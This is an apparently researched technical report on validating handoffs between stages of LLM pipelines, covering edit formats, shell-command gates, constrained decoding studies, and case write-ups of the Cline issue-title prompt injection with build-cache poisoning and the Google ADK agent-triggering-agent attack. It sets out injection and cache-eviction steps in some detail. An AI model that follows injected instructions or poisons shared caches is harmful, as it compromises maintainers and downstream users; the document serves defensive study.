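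An older LangChain flaw involved no typed interface. In early 2023, LangChain's math chain asked a model to turn a question into Python code and then ran whatever the model wrote. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes how the company's security testers told the model to repeat some code exactly instead of solving a problem, and the chain ran that code. The flaw, CVE-2023-29374, scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and LangChain had blocked this exploit by version 0.0.141. LangChain's *LLMMathChain* suggests replacing the chain with a calculator tool that passes a mathematical expression to a library called numexpr. That is narrower than running Python, but the expression is still a free-text string, and OSV's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* records that an attacker could run arbitrary code through numexpr in a later 2023 version of LangChain.

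### Line numbers and quoted text

The choice of fields can make a producer's output easier or harder for the consumer to check. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this with edits to program files. A coding agent typically reads a file, decides on a change and sends an edit to a separate program that applies it. Suppose the edit replaces lines 40 to 52, but somebody has added a line near the top since the agent read the file. The program replaces the wrong lines and reports success, because 40 and 52 are still valid line numbers. If the edit instead quotes the text to be replaced, the program can search for that text and reject the edit when it isn't there.

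Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 real Python files and determined the correct result of each edit before any program applied it. He wrote the edits in several formats, then changed the files' indentation or added and removed lines above the target, for 23,040 trials. A trial could end in success, a clean failure that the agent can notice and retry, or a silent failure, where the program changes the wrong place without reporting an error. The table shows the results for edits at a single place after the file had changed.

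| How the edit identifies its target | Applied correctly | Silently wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted text, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff (changed lines with some surrounding text) | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

All five worked every time on unchanged files. Each row pools the changes that apply to that format, so the success rates aren't strictly comparable.

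The 99.1% follows almost directly from the design, because an edit by line number goes wrong once the lines have moved. How often coding agents damage files in practice depends on how often files change between reading and editing, so the 99.1% is not an estimate of that rate. The other formats gave the program something to compare with the file, which is the more useful result. Naming the function to be replaced was less reliable. It replaced the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contained several functions with the same name.

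The zero rates of silent failure also depend on the program refusing ambiguous matches. When Althoubi had it accept the first match instead, exact matching failed silently in 2.0% of trials. The silent failure rate for approximate matching rose to 39.3% when one edit changed several places, because each quoted passage was shorter and easier to confuse with another.

Althoubi's own program, Robust-Apply, looks for a unique match and refuses the edit if the quoted passage is too short. It accepts an approximate match only if the similarity score is at least 0.90 and beats the next-best candidate by 0.20. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but on changed files it applied only 51% of single-place edits, while ordinary approximate matching applied 98%. Althoubi considers the looser method reasonable when later tests or reviews will catch a wrong edit, and advises against it otherwise.

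### Checks on shell commands

The same paper tests a gate for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs on a computer. The gate checks whether the shell can parse the command, whether the named program exists, and whether the program's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Each check usually took under three milliseconds.

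The checks on syntax and program names raised no false alarms and caught half of the invalid commands. That share reflects the test design, since Althoubi created equal numbers of four kinds of invalid command and these checks cover two of them. All 198 false alarms came from the check on options, because the gate had failed to extract some real options from the help text. He therefore suggests blocking commands that fail the syntax or program-name check, but only issuing a warning for a suspicious option. Even the blocking checks could reject a valid command, because a program can be available under an alias that the gate doesn't recognize.

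None of this measures how often real agents make such mistakes. Althoubi checked only 42 commands and nine edits from an actual model, and all were valid. His gates are also designed on the assumption that nobody is attacking, and they establish only that an action can be carried out as written. A command that deletes the wrong customer's records can pass every check, so deciding which commands to permit requires a separate control, such as an allowlist.

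### Which fields to require

Althoubi's results seem to conflict with the rule in type-directed privilege separation. Line numbers are integers, so they satisfy that rule, yet the program can't check them against the file. Quoted text is checkable, but it is free text, which the rule excludes. The conflict mostly disappears if ordinary code handles the quotation. Free text is dangerous when a model may follow it or an interpreter may run it, and a program that only compares two strings does neither. (The replacement text is another matter, since it ends up in the file and may run later.)

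An order number in the refund pipeline has the same weakness as a line number. If the first model writes 4417 instead of 4471, the payment service receives a valid order number and may refund a stranger. The shop could also require the record to include the sender's email address, and have ordinary code copy it from the message. If the payment service has access to the order records, it could then compare that address with the one on order 4417 and refuse to pay. The address has to come from the message, because if a stage fills it in by looking up order 4417, the two addresses will always match.

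## A valid calendar request with the wrong duration: constrained decoding

Constrained decoding keeps a model from writing a malformed record. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a new model with this feature matched complex schemas in 100% of the company's own tests, while an older model without it scored under 40%.

Model output can match the required format and still contain wrong values. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn meeting requests into calendar entries. When asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model using constrained decoding produced a valid entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. Over 200 requests, correct entries fell from 91.5% without constrained decoding to 48.0% with it, although every entry was valid in both cases. Blocking tokens alone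 probably can't account for such a large drop.

### How the decoder blocks tokens

Before the model starts writing, software called a grammar engine compiles the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for what may come next in each. After the name of a number field, for example, the automaton allows a digit but not a letter. The model then writes its output one token at a time:

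1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The engine sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero. This is the mask.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The decoder picks a token and appends it to the text, and the automaton moves to its next state.

The loop stops when the decoder picks the end token, which the mask allows only once the object is complete. For an allowed token s, the rescaling in step 3 is

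P′(s) = P(s) / Z

where P(s) is the model's probability for s given the prompt and the text so far, and Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens. When Z is 0.98, the mask hardly matters. When Z is 0.01, the model had put 99% of its probability on tokens that the schema forbids, and the engine multiplies what is left by 100.

Suppose the shop's first model reads an email about an espresso machine that cost $1,250. JSON numbers can't contain thousands separators, and a comma after a number ends the field. The model has just written the digit 1 in the amount field, and these are the (invented) probabilities for what comes next:

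| Amount so far | Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | comma | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 and a comma | 250 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1 and a comma | quotation mark, opening the next field | 0.01 | 1 |

The engine allows the comma because a comma can validly follow a number. At the next step it has to block the 250, so the model can only continue by opening the next field. The result is a valid record with an amount of $1, which occurs in 90% of cases. Without the mask, the model would have written that record in only 0.9% of cases, the invalid "1,250" in 89.1%, and the correct 1250 in 10%.

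The problem is that the mask checks only the next token. If a program instead let the model finish each record, discarded invalid ones and tried again, about 92% of the records it kept would contain 1250. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical case, in which an engine blocks the comma in "89,000" and the model then writes 890000.

### Can masking make a model less accurate?

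Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it can't, under certain conditions. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities, so masking divides the probability of any valid answer by the product of the Z values along the way:

P′(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Z is at most 1, so the mask can raise the probability of a correct, valid answer but never lower it. The proof assumes that the prompt, the expected format and any preceding reasoning are the same with and without the mask, and that the schema permits the correct answer.

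The espresso machine example is consistent with this, since the correct 1250 has a probability of 10% before and after masking. But the proof counts "1,250" as a wrong answer because a program can't extract it in the required format. By that standard, the mask did no harm, since it replaced one wrong answer with another. The two errors have very different effects on the shop, though, because a parser rejects the record with "1,250" and the run stops, while the record with 1 goes through and the customer gets a dollar.

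### What went wrong in the calendar test

Ray's test required Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to name the calendar tool and fill in a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. The schema fixed a pattern for the date and start time, and allowed any whole number from 1 upward for the duration. A program compared every field except the title with the expected value.

| Result, out of 200 | JSON requested in the prompt only | Schema enforced in the decoder |
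| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 183 | 96 |
| Wrong duration only | 8 | 102 |
| Wrong topic only | 7 | 0 |
| Several wrong fields | 2 | 2 |

All 104 failures under enforcement include a wrong duration. Ray doesn't explain why 30 became 180.

The proof makes the result puzzling, because all 200 entries in the prompt-only run already satisfied the schema. If the prompt had been the same in both runs and the engine had enforced exactly that schema, the mask would have had almost nothing to block, and the 183 correct entries should mostly have stayed correct. Something else probably differed. An engine can be stricter than the schema, for instance by requiring one order of fields, which forces the model into output it would otherwise be unlikely to produce. The prompts may also have differed. The one template that Ray prints doesn't list the field names, and a model this small could hardly have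 guessed "start_time" and "duration_minutes" 200 times, so the prompt-only run must have included more than that template.

Nearly all the damage is also in the only number field, which is odd because a general loss of ability should have affected dates and topics as well. A fault in how the software handled that one field seems at least as likely. Somebody who had switched the feature on would still have booked 104 meetings of the wrong length, but the 43.5-point loss is a result for one model on one software setup, and a poor estimate of the loss masking causes in general.

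Ray's larger experiment collected 15,000 outputs from three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on five kinds of short puzzle. Enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised validity from 61.5% to 100%. The share of outputs containing the right answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, but many of the right answers produced without enforcement were in malformed JSON that no program could use. The share of outputs that were both valid and right fell only slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%. Valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, so errors that a parser would have stopped now reached the next stage.

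### Reason free, constrain late

Ray advises developers to "reason free, constrain late", which means letting the model solve the problem in ordinary text and imposing the format only on the finished answer. If the schema accepts only an answer, the model can't work through the problem in text first, and small models in particular seem to need to do so.

In a smaller study of four models, with 20 examples per type of puzzle, an answer-only schema produced 26.8% correct answers. A schema with an extra field for the model's reasoning produced 36.5%, and free reasoning followed by packaging produced 40.7%, with every output valid. Ray treats these figures as a guide to design, not as conclusive. The calendar test adds no evidence on this point because its 91.5% for late packaging comes from a program that rewrote the prompt-only entries in a standard form, so the score could not have been different.

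Late packaging also adds another handoff. Little can go wrong if ordinary code does the packaging, but a second model that reads the first one's reasoning and fills in the fields is a new producer and can copy a number wrongly.

### Larger models

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran a test similar to the calendar one on models about five times as large. The models had to call functions from a public benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and a program compared each call with the expected function and arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time without schema enforcement, and adding it left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. On Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised validity from 84.5% to 100% and accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%. These results match what the proof predicts. They also show that a format guarantee contributes little to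 accuracy, since more than four in ten calls were still wrong when all of them were valid.

Verma's results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, are less reassuring. Asking for JSON in the prompt made little difference, but enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3, from 80.5% to 55.2%. Geng and colleagues had tested the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark, and its accuracy rose from 80.1% without enforcement to between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, depending on the engine. Their schema had a reasoning field before the answer field. If Verma's grammar didn't allow reasoning before the answer, that would explain most of the difference, though the two tests also used different prompts and software.

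Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters with and without enforcing the output format, keeping the prompt and expected format fixed. Enforcement maintained or improved accuracy. In one task, which required joining the last letters of several words, a second model extracted the answer from Qwen3.5-9B's free reasoning. Enforcing the format of the extraction step raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%.

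Constrained decoding often helps even small models. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and found that every output was valid when the schema was enforced. Accuracy rose for four models and stayed essentially perfect for the fifth. The clearest gains came from prices that a model had written as text ("4.98") where the schema required a number. With only 14 tasks, one task can move a model's score by about seven percentage points.

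The failures Chavan reports are more informative than the averages. One task required two function calls, first a web search and then an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without enforcement, and the schema accepted this because it required only one call. Another model made both calls and scored full marks for including every parameter, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

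The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that constrained decoding makes models less accurate, and model size is probably not the deciding factor. Accuracy drops when the schema cuts off the model's reasoning, when the prompt and format don't match, or when the decoding engine itself is faulty. A team can check whether its own setup is affected by running its model on its schema with enforcement on and off, then comparing the number of correct values.

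### When the right output is no action

A schema can also limit a field to the names of permitted functions. The model then can't invent a function, but it can still pick the wrong one. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), models that had to choose from valid names without reasoning first picked the wrong function in 24.5% of cases at 1.5 billion parameters and 9.5% at 7 billion.

Constrained decoding can make a model more likely to call a function when none is appropriate. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three small Qwen models on 200 requests, in English and in Korean, that none of the ten listed tools could fulfill. "None" was always a permitted answer, but enforcing the list produced fewer correct "None" answers than free generation in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, fell from 57.0% to 48.2%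 in English and barely changed in Korean. Enforcement helped all the models on requests that did need a tool, so a team that measured only those requests would see an improvement and miss the unwanted calls.

Even without constrained decoding, models differ in how reliably they refrain from making unnecessary calls. Verma found that Mistral-7B refrained in only 46.0% of the cases where it should have made no call, compared with 91.5% for Qwen3-8B, although their accuracy on ordinary calls was similar.

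The refund pipeline's decision field therefore needs values such as "no refund" and "ask a person," and someone should test how often the model picks them when it should. Required fields raise the same problem. If the schema demands an order number and the email has none, the mask blocks every way of leaving it out, and the model will write some number, so the field has to allow an explicit empty value. Developers can make a field required without noticing. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation, the company's Java library marks every field as required when it derives a schema from a program's classes, even a field that the developer has annotated as optional.

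### How often are valid values wrong?

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest figures. Each of the 21 models received a text, a question and a schema, and each field of its answer was compared with a reference. The benchmark has 5,000 records from Wikipedia passages, 209 from scanned documents and 115 from meetings, with the scans and recordings already converted to text.

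OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, came first overall. It produced valid output for 99.3% of the records, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference exactly, and 46.9% of its objects were right in every field. These averages give complex schemas more weight. No model matched more than 80.4% of values exactly. One model recorded a product's target age as 25 to 35 years when the meeting transcript said 15 to 35.

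The true error rate is probably well below one value in five, because the scoring is strict. "United States" scores zero where the reference says "American," and so do correct items listed in a different order. One of the example schemas has a free-text field for reasoning, which a model would have to match word for word to get a perfect object. GPT-5.4 scores 86.9% on a softer measure that gives credit for overlapping words. The models also ran with reasoning switched off wherever possible, on the grounds that extraction is mostly copying, so they might do better with it on.

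They also have a commercial interest. Their company, JigsawStack, sells extraction tools, so it benefits if general models look unreliable, and it entered its own extraction model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth. This is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but it matters less for the gap between validity and accuracy, which appears for every model, including theirs.

None of these scores involved constrained decoding, since the models saw the schema only in the prompt. The benchmark tested schema enforcement separately, for three models on the meeting records. With enforcement, value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. GPT-5.4's validity fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, which shouldn't happen with a guaranteed format. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but all runs had a limit of 2,048 output tokens, so truncation is one possibility.

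### A validator outside the decoder

The alternative to masking is to let the model write freely, run an ordinary validator on the output, and return failed output to the model with the error message. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (2025), compared the two approaches on 9,558 real schemas collected by Geng and colleagues. They allowed up to five retries and measured coverage, the share of schemas for which a method eventually produced valid output.

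| Model and method | Coverage | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano, provider's enforcement | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, validator and retries | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, provider's enforcement | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, validator and retries | 98% | 3.1 s |

Both models produced valid output for 86% to 91% of schemas on the first unconstrained attempt. Discarding invalid output and trying again raised this to 94% and 97%, and adding error messages to the retry made a clear difference only on the hardest schemas. The study reports an overall extra time of one to three seconds per schema.

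In the earlier tests by Geng and colleagues, OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the difficult schemas from GitHub and 89% of a set written for function calls, but between 92% and 100% of its outputs were valid when it accepted the schema. The 50.2% should not be read as a claim that half of all constrained outputs are invalid. The service rejects some schemas because grammar engines handle only part of the JSON Schema language. They have trouble with minimum and maximum values, for example, and with rules that make one field depend on another. A developer usually learns about these rejections during setup.

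The gap also depends heavily on the schema. GPT-5 nano reached 97.0% with enforcement and 98.8% with the validator on the function-call set, but 33.4% and 95.5% on the difficult GitHub set. A five-field refund record is much closer to the function calls, so coverage gives little reason to prefer either method in that pipeline.

Open-source engines can fail in a way that is harder to notice, by accepting a schema without enforcing all of it. Geng and colleagues ran four of them on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar rejected few schemas, but in 38 categories it let through at least one output that the schema forbids. Guidance did so in one category.

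A retry after failed validation can produce a valid but wrong value, just as a mask can, and *Good-Enough Structured Generation* measured only whether the final output was valid. If the validator reports a missing order number, the easiest way for the model to pass is to make one up. But the validator makes the first failure visible, so the pipeline can record it or pass the email to a person, whereas a mask leaves no such trace.

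The two methods work well together. The producer can enforce the simple parts of the format in the decoder. In Verma's tests, this slowed generation on a current engine by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27. The consumer can then run a standard validator with the full schema, including the limits and cross-field rules that the decoder can't enforce. Anthropic's Python library already does roughly this. It transforms the developer's schema, sends it with the request, and validates the response.

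### What the consumer still has to check

A provider's guarantee applies only to output the model has finished. OpenAI warns that a response may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its token limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists similar cases, and every successful response includes a field that records why the model stopped. Refusals and truncated answers both arrive as successful responses, so a consumer that checks only for errors would treat them as normal output. The consumer therefore has to check the stop reason before using the data.

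Truncated JSON normally fails to parse because its closing brackets are missing. Some parsers add the missing brackets, which is dangerous in a pipeline that moves money. If the amount is the last field and the output stops after the first digit of 38.50, the repaired record has every field and is valid, but the customer gets $3 instead of $38.50. The stage that reads the output should use a strict parser and discard anything the model didn't finish.

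After checking the stop reason and the full schema, the consumer still has to check the values, which requires information from outside the record, as with the figures in the financial report. A 120-minute limit in the validator would have stopped the 180-minute meeting with Leo but let a 90-minute one through. To catch both, a gate has to compare the duration with the original request, which a calendar service doesn't normally receive. The stage that runs the model does receive it, so the comparison is easiest to make there, with ordinary code that looks for the number 30 in the user's message.

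## The Cline release: an issue-sorting agent and a shared build cache

All the gates discussed so far check something that one stage passes to the next, such as a figure, a saved object or a calendar entry. In February 2026, someone released an altered version of Cline, a widely used open-source coding tool. The attack probably began with a model that passed nothing to the release process.

### From the first report to the altered release

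On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added an AI agent to sort issues, which are bug reports and requests that people submit on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and each new one started a workflow (a scripted job on GitHub's servers) that asked Anthropic's Claude to analyze it and respond. The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could edit files, browse the web and run shell commands.

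The security researcher Adnan Khan saw that this left the agent open to prompt injection and reported it privately to Cline on January 1. He tried three more times over the next five weeks, received only a ticket number, and published his findings on February 9. According to Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), Cline fixed the problem only after he published. It removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its release credentials. One of these was a token that lets anyone who holds it publish new versions of the package on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages.

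Cline deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one kept working. On February 10, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had valid Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the company had looked at npm's organization-level page, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one.

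At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used this token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked the altered one deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

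*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000, which is close to the tool's normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the release, or about 4,650 every eight hours. Some downloads come from automated builds, so 4,000 downloads doesn't mean 4,000 affected people.

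Cline's advisory rates the severity as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious. That rating fairly describes the damage, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that the same method could have installed a program that steals passwords.

### What the sorting agent and the release process shared

The sorting workflow had few formal permissions. It could read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret it could directly access was the key for using Claude. A separate release process held the publishing tokens, and it built and published a test version every night at about 2 a.m. UTC. That process received no messages from the sorting agent and didn't read issues.

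The sorting and release workflows shared a cache. Building Cline requires many third-party packages, and GitHub lets one workflow save them and a later one restore them, which avoids downloading them every night. At the time, any workflow that ran on a repository's main branch could read and write this cache, even if its script never mentioned caching. An attacker who could run code in the sorting workflow could therefore leave files in the cache for the release process to pick up.

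An attacker could replace entries in the cache even though GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite an existing entry and the sorting workflow had no permission to delete one. GitHub discards the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, so an attacker could fill the cache with junk until the real entries disappeared, then save altered ones under the same names. This became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began discarding entries immediately instead of once a day.

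Second, the release process looked for its packages under a name computed from the lock file, which lists the exact package versions the project uses. According to a comment in the script, the process would reuse a cache entry only if the lock file matched exactly. Unlike the checksum of Saltzer and colleagues, this name is computed from the list and not from the files, so a match shows which packages the entry should contain but not which files are actually in it. Cline's lock file is also public, so an outsider could compute the right name.

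If the release process restored altered files, it could run an attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens could publish regular versions of Cline as well as test versions. The two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension issue tokens per publisher, and npm issues them per package. Cline used the same publisher and npm package for both kinds of version.

Cline's regular release process was better protected because it didn't use the cache and required a maintainer's approval. But anyone with a nightly token could publish to the registry without going through that process.

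### How the attacker probably got the token

Cline confirms that the agent was open to prompt injection, that the two workflows shared a cache, and that the attacker used the token Cline had failed to revoke. But it describes the cache attack only as something an attacker "could" do. SafeDep noted after the release that nobody had publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

Khan demonstrated the first step in a copy of Cline's repository, where the model followed his injected instruction and ran his code in every attempt. For the remaining steps, he relied on Cline's release scripts, the registries' rules for tokens, and his earlier work on cache attacks, for which he had published a tool. In a later note, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he said he had not tested on Cline's own repository.

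In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched a public archive of GitHub activity and found a link to a real attacker. On January 28, an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation opened an issue in Cline's real repository and closed it about five minutes later. The issue's title closely followed Khan's tests. Khan's test copy had been public, and Bargury infers that the attacker found the method there, 12 days before Khan published it. Khan had also noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly releases between January 31 and February 3, of the kind his own tool causes when it malfunctions.

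Bargury could not recover the script that the injected instruction would have downloaded, so what the script did in Cline's repository has to be inferred. The cache is still the most likely route, since the issue, the failures and the anonymous email all came within two weeks and fit that explanation. Some accounts treat this route as established. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* describes each step as fact, and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's publication. The altered release came out on that date, but if Bargury is right, the attack on the sorting agent happened before Khan published.

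The failure to revoke the token certainly contributed to the February 17 release. Better control of the agent and the cache would have closed a weakness that Cline acknowledges, but it would have prevented this release only if the attacker used that route, which is uncertain.

### Where a check could have stopped the chain

| Check | Who would own it | What Cline changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit who can start the agent | The sorting workflow | Removed the workflow |
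| Limit the agent's tools | The sorting workflow | Removed the workflow |
| Keep the caches separate | GitHub and the release process | Stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials |
| Verify restored files before running them | The release process | No longer needed there, since it restores none |
| Use short-lived publishing credentials | The release process and the registry | Moved npm publishing to them |
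| Confirm that a revoked token no longer works | Cline's maintainers | Required verification when replacing credentials |
| Reject a release with no provenance | The registry or the installer | Publishes with provenance that others can check |

The first check conflicts with the agent's purpose, because most people who report bugs are strangers. Restricting the agent's tools would have interfered with that purpose much less. Khan recommended removing the agent's ability to run shell commands or change files, and letting it only read files and perform the GitHub operations it needed. Those abilities are enough for labeling issues and writing a first reply.

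A narrower restriction that let the agent install software only from Cline's own repository might not have worked. Snyk explains that GitHub makes changes in someone's copy of a repository reachable through the original's address, so the instruction in Khan's test appeared to point to Cline. The installation also ran the attacker's script automatically, before the model could examine it.

GitHub has since changed the cache for everyone. On June 26, it announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that workflows outsiders can start may read the main branch's shared cache but can no longer write to it. This would have blocked the suspected route from Cline's sorting agent. GitHub was best placed to make this change because Cline's sorting script didn't mention the cache and its maintainers could easily have overlooked it.

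But GitHub's rule depends on the event that starts a workflow, not on what a model reads during it. Scheduled workflows keep their write access, so if Cline had sorted each day's issues in a nightly batch, the agent would have read the same text from strangers and could still write to the cache today. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* lists the general case, where an outsider's input reaches a trusted workflow that can write to the cache, among the remaining risks. GitHub now also lets maintainers restrict cache access for a single workflow or job, so they can fix this themselves if they notice it.

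The release process should verify the files it restores from the cache, because it is about to run them. Checking only the packages is not enough. Cline's nightly script already reinstalled its packages after restoring the cache, but Khan's tool gets around this by changing a routine cleanup step that runs at the end of the job and isn't part of the packages. For a job that holds publishing tokens, it is simpler not to restore a cache at all, and Khan thought the few minutes saved per build did not justify the risk.

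*Producing artifacts*, part of the industry standard SLSA, sets a stricter general rule that builds at its higher security level must run without unintended outside influence, including from other builds in the same project. Two workflows in one repository shouldn't trust each other's files merely because the same team owns both.

### Credentials and provenance

With npm's "trusted publishing," a GitHub workflow receives a credential that expires quickly, so there is no long-lived token to steal. The release also carries signed provenance identifying the repository and workflow that built it. Plate concludes from the registry's data that Cline had already turned on trusted publishing but had not disabled publishing with older tokens. grith says Cline wasn't using trusted publishing yet, and the advisory presents adopting it as part of the response. In either case, npm accepted a release authenticated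 only by an old token.

The registry already had the information needed to flag the release. StepSecurity, the monitoring company that published Likhith's account, flagged it after 14 minutes because it came from a user account instead of the usual workflow and had no provenance, but the package was already public. SLSA describes two checks that would act sooner. The registry can refuse an upload that wasn't built from the project's official repository, or the installer can refuse a package that no trusted system built. Either could have stopped the February 17 release, regardless of how the attacker got the token. These checks are close to the final check that Saltzer and colleagues favored, and they protect users even when the producer has mismanaged its credentials.

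grith argues that the move to short-lived credentials would have prevented the attack on its own. That is probably right for the release on February 17, which came eight days after Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow. It isn't right for an attacker who acts while the nightly job is running. Such an attacker could alter the package before the job publishes it, and the job would then attach valid provenance. trackr.live describes another incident in which this happened. The release workflow restored a poisoned cache, and the signed record correctly identified a build that was already compromised. Provenance shows where a package was built, so it can replace trust in whoever holds a token, but it can't replace isolation of the build.

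A much simpler test could have caught Cline's failed revocation. The maintainers checked an incomplete list of tokens. Trying the exposed token itself would have shown that it still worked, and they had six days to do so after Khan forwarded the warning.

### Trust carried by shared files, memory and credentials

A gate on the sorting agent's messages would not have stopped this chain. The agent was meant to respond to an issue. A schema could have limited its labels to a fixed list, and a checking model could have confirmed that its reply was relevant and polite. The agent could have passed both checks while code in the same workflow filled the cache.

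The cache was a handoff because files written by one workflow became input to another. But nobody had designed it as one, so nobody was responsible for checking what passed through it. A shared folder, a database or an agent's long-term memory can also connect two stages this way, as can a public comment that starts another agent. A shared credential passes on authority instead of data. Anyone who could run code in a test build could use Cline's nightly token to publish to all of Cline's users.

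The refund pipeline would have the same weakness if the shop, for convenience, gave the first model a tool for updating the customer account details that the payment service reads. Suppose an email with injected instructions gets the model to replace the account saved for order 4471. The model then passes on an accurate record: the right order, $38.50, a broken kettle. The second model correctly approves the refund, and the payment service sends the money to the attacker's account even though every message between the stages was correct. Hardy's remedy, a reference to the original payment, would prevent this as long as the stage that reads emails can't change the payment record.

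A team can find such connections by listing everything each stage can write, including through its tools and the platform's default permissions, and comparing that with everything later stages read or run. A diagram of the messages between stages won't show them. Each overlap needs either an owner for the check or a permissions change that removes the overlap. If a stage has a shell, the list of what it can write has to include everything that any command in that environment could change, even if the prompt only asks the model to sort issues.

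## Google's ADK repository: one agent's comment starts another agent

An agent can influence a later stage with far less access than a shell provides. Google keeps a public repository for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source library for building AI agents. One agent in the repository could only read strangers' contributions, label them and comment on them. Its comments could start a second agent with more authority, as Lisichkin (2026) explains in *I'll Just Call You*, a report for the company Pillar Security.

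### From a pull request to a privileged agent

The first agent sorted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Anyone with a GitHub account can open one, and each new pull request started a workflow in which the agent read it and responded.

When a comment opened with a certain keyword, a dispatching workflow passed it to the second agent as a prompt. The workflow did this only for comments from accounts with some standing in the project, such as members and collaborators.

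The sorting agent had such an account. It posted as "adk-bot," an ordinary user account with collaborator status, and not as one of the bot identities that GitHub provides for automation. The ADK team had created a long-lived access token for the account and given it to the agent. An attack could therefore go as follows:

1. A stranger opens a pull request with an injected instruction in its description.
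2. The sorting agent follows the instruction and posts a comment that contains the keyword and a request composed by the stranger.
3. The dispatching workflow finds the keyword and checks the account. The account is a collaborator's, so the check passes.
4. The second agent receives the request and carries it out with its own access token.

### What the check verified

The check in step 3 correctly established that a trusted account had posted the comment, but not whether a person had written it or whose request it carried. Nobody could have determined either from the comment alone, because it shows an account name and some text but nothing about what its author had just read.

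This is the confused deputy problem, with the sorting agent as the deputy. Like the operating system that let Hardy's compiler overwrite the billing file, the dispatching workflow checked only whether the deputy had permission. The adk-bot account did have permission, so the check gave the correct result, but it did not cover the person behind the request.

Tyler Close's paper *ACLs Don't* extends the point to any system that grants access by looking up the requester on a list. According to *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list post with a machine-written summary of the paper, Close argues that such a system can't avoid the problem once it involves three parties who distrust one another. The system identifies the immediate sender but not who prompted the request further back.

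The UK government's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, suggests treating every language model that reads outside text as an "inherently confusable deputy." The Record, a security news site, adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't work on language models. That is fair for the model itself, but the dispatching workflow was ordinary code, which can check more than an account name before it starts an agent.

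### How far the test went

Lisichkin rebuilt the workflows in a project of his own and ran the attack there, not on Google's repository, with one of his own accounts in the role of adk-bot. At first the sorting agent ignored his injected text, because its instructions told it to apply the project's rules for contributions. He then presented the request as a step those rules required, and the agent posted the comment. The comment started the second agent, which replied with a list of its tools.

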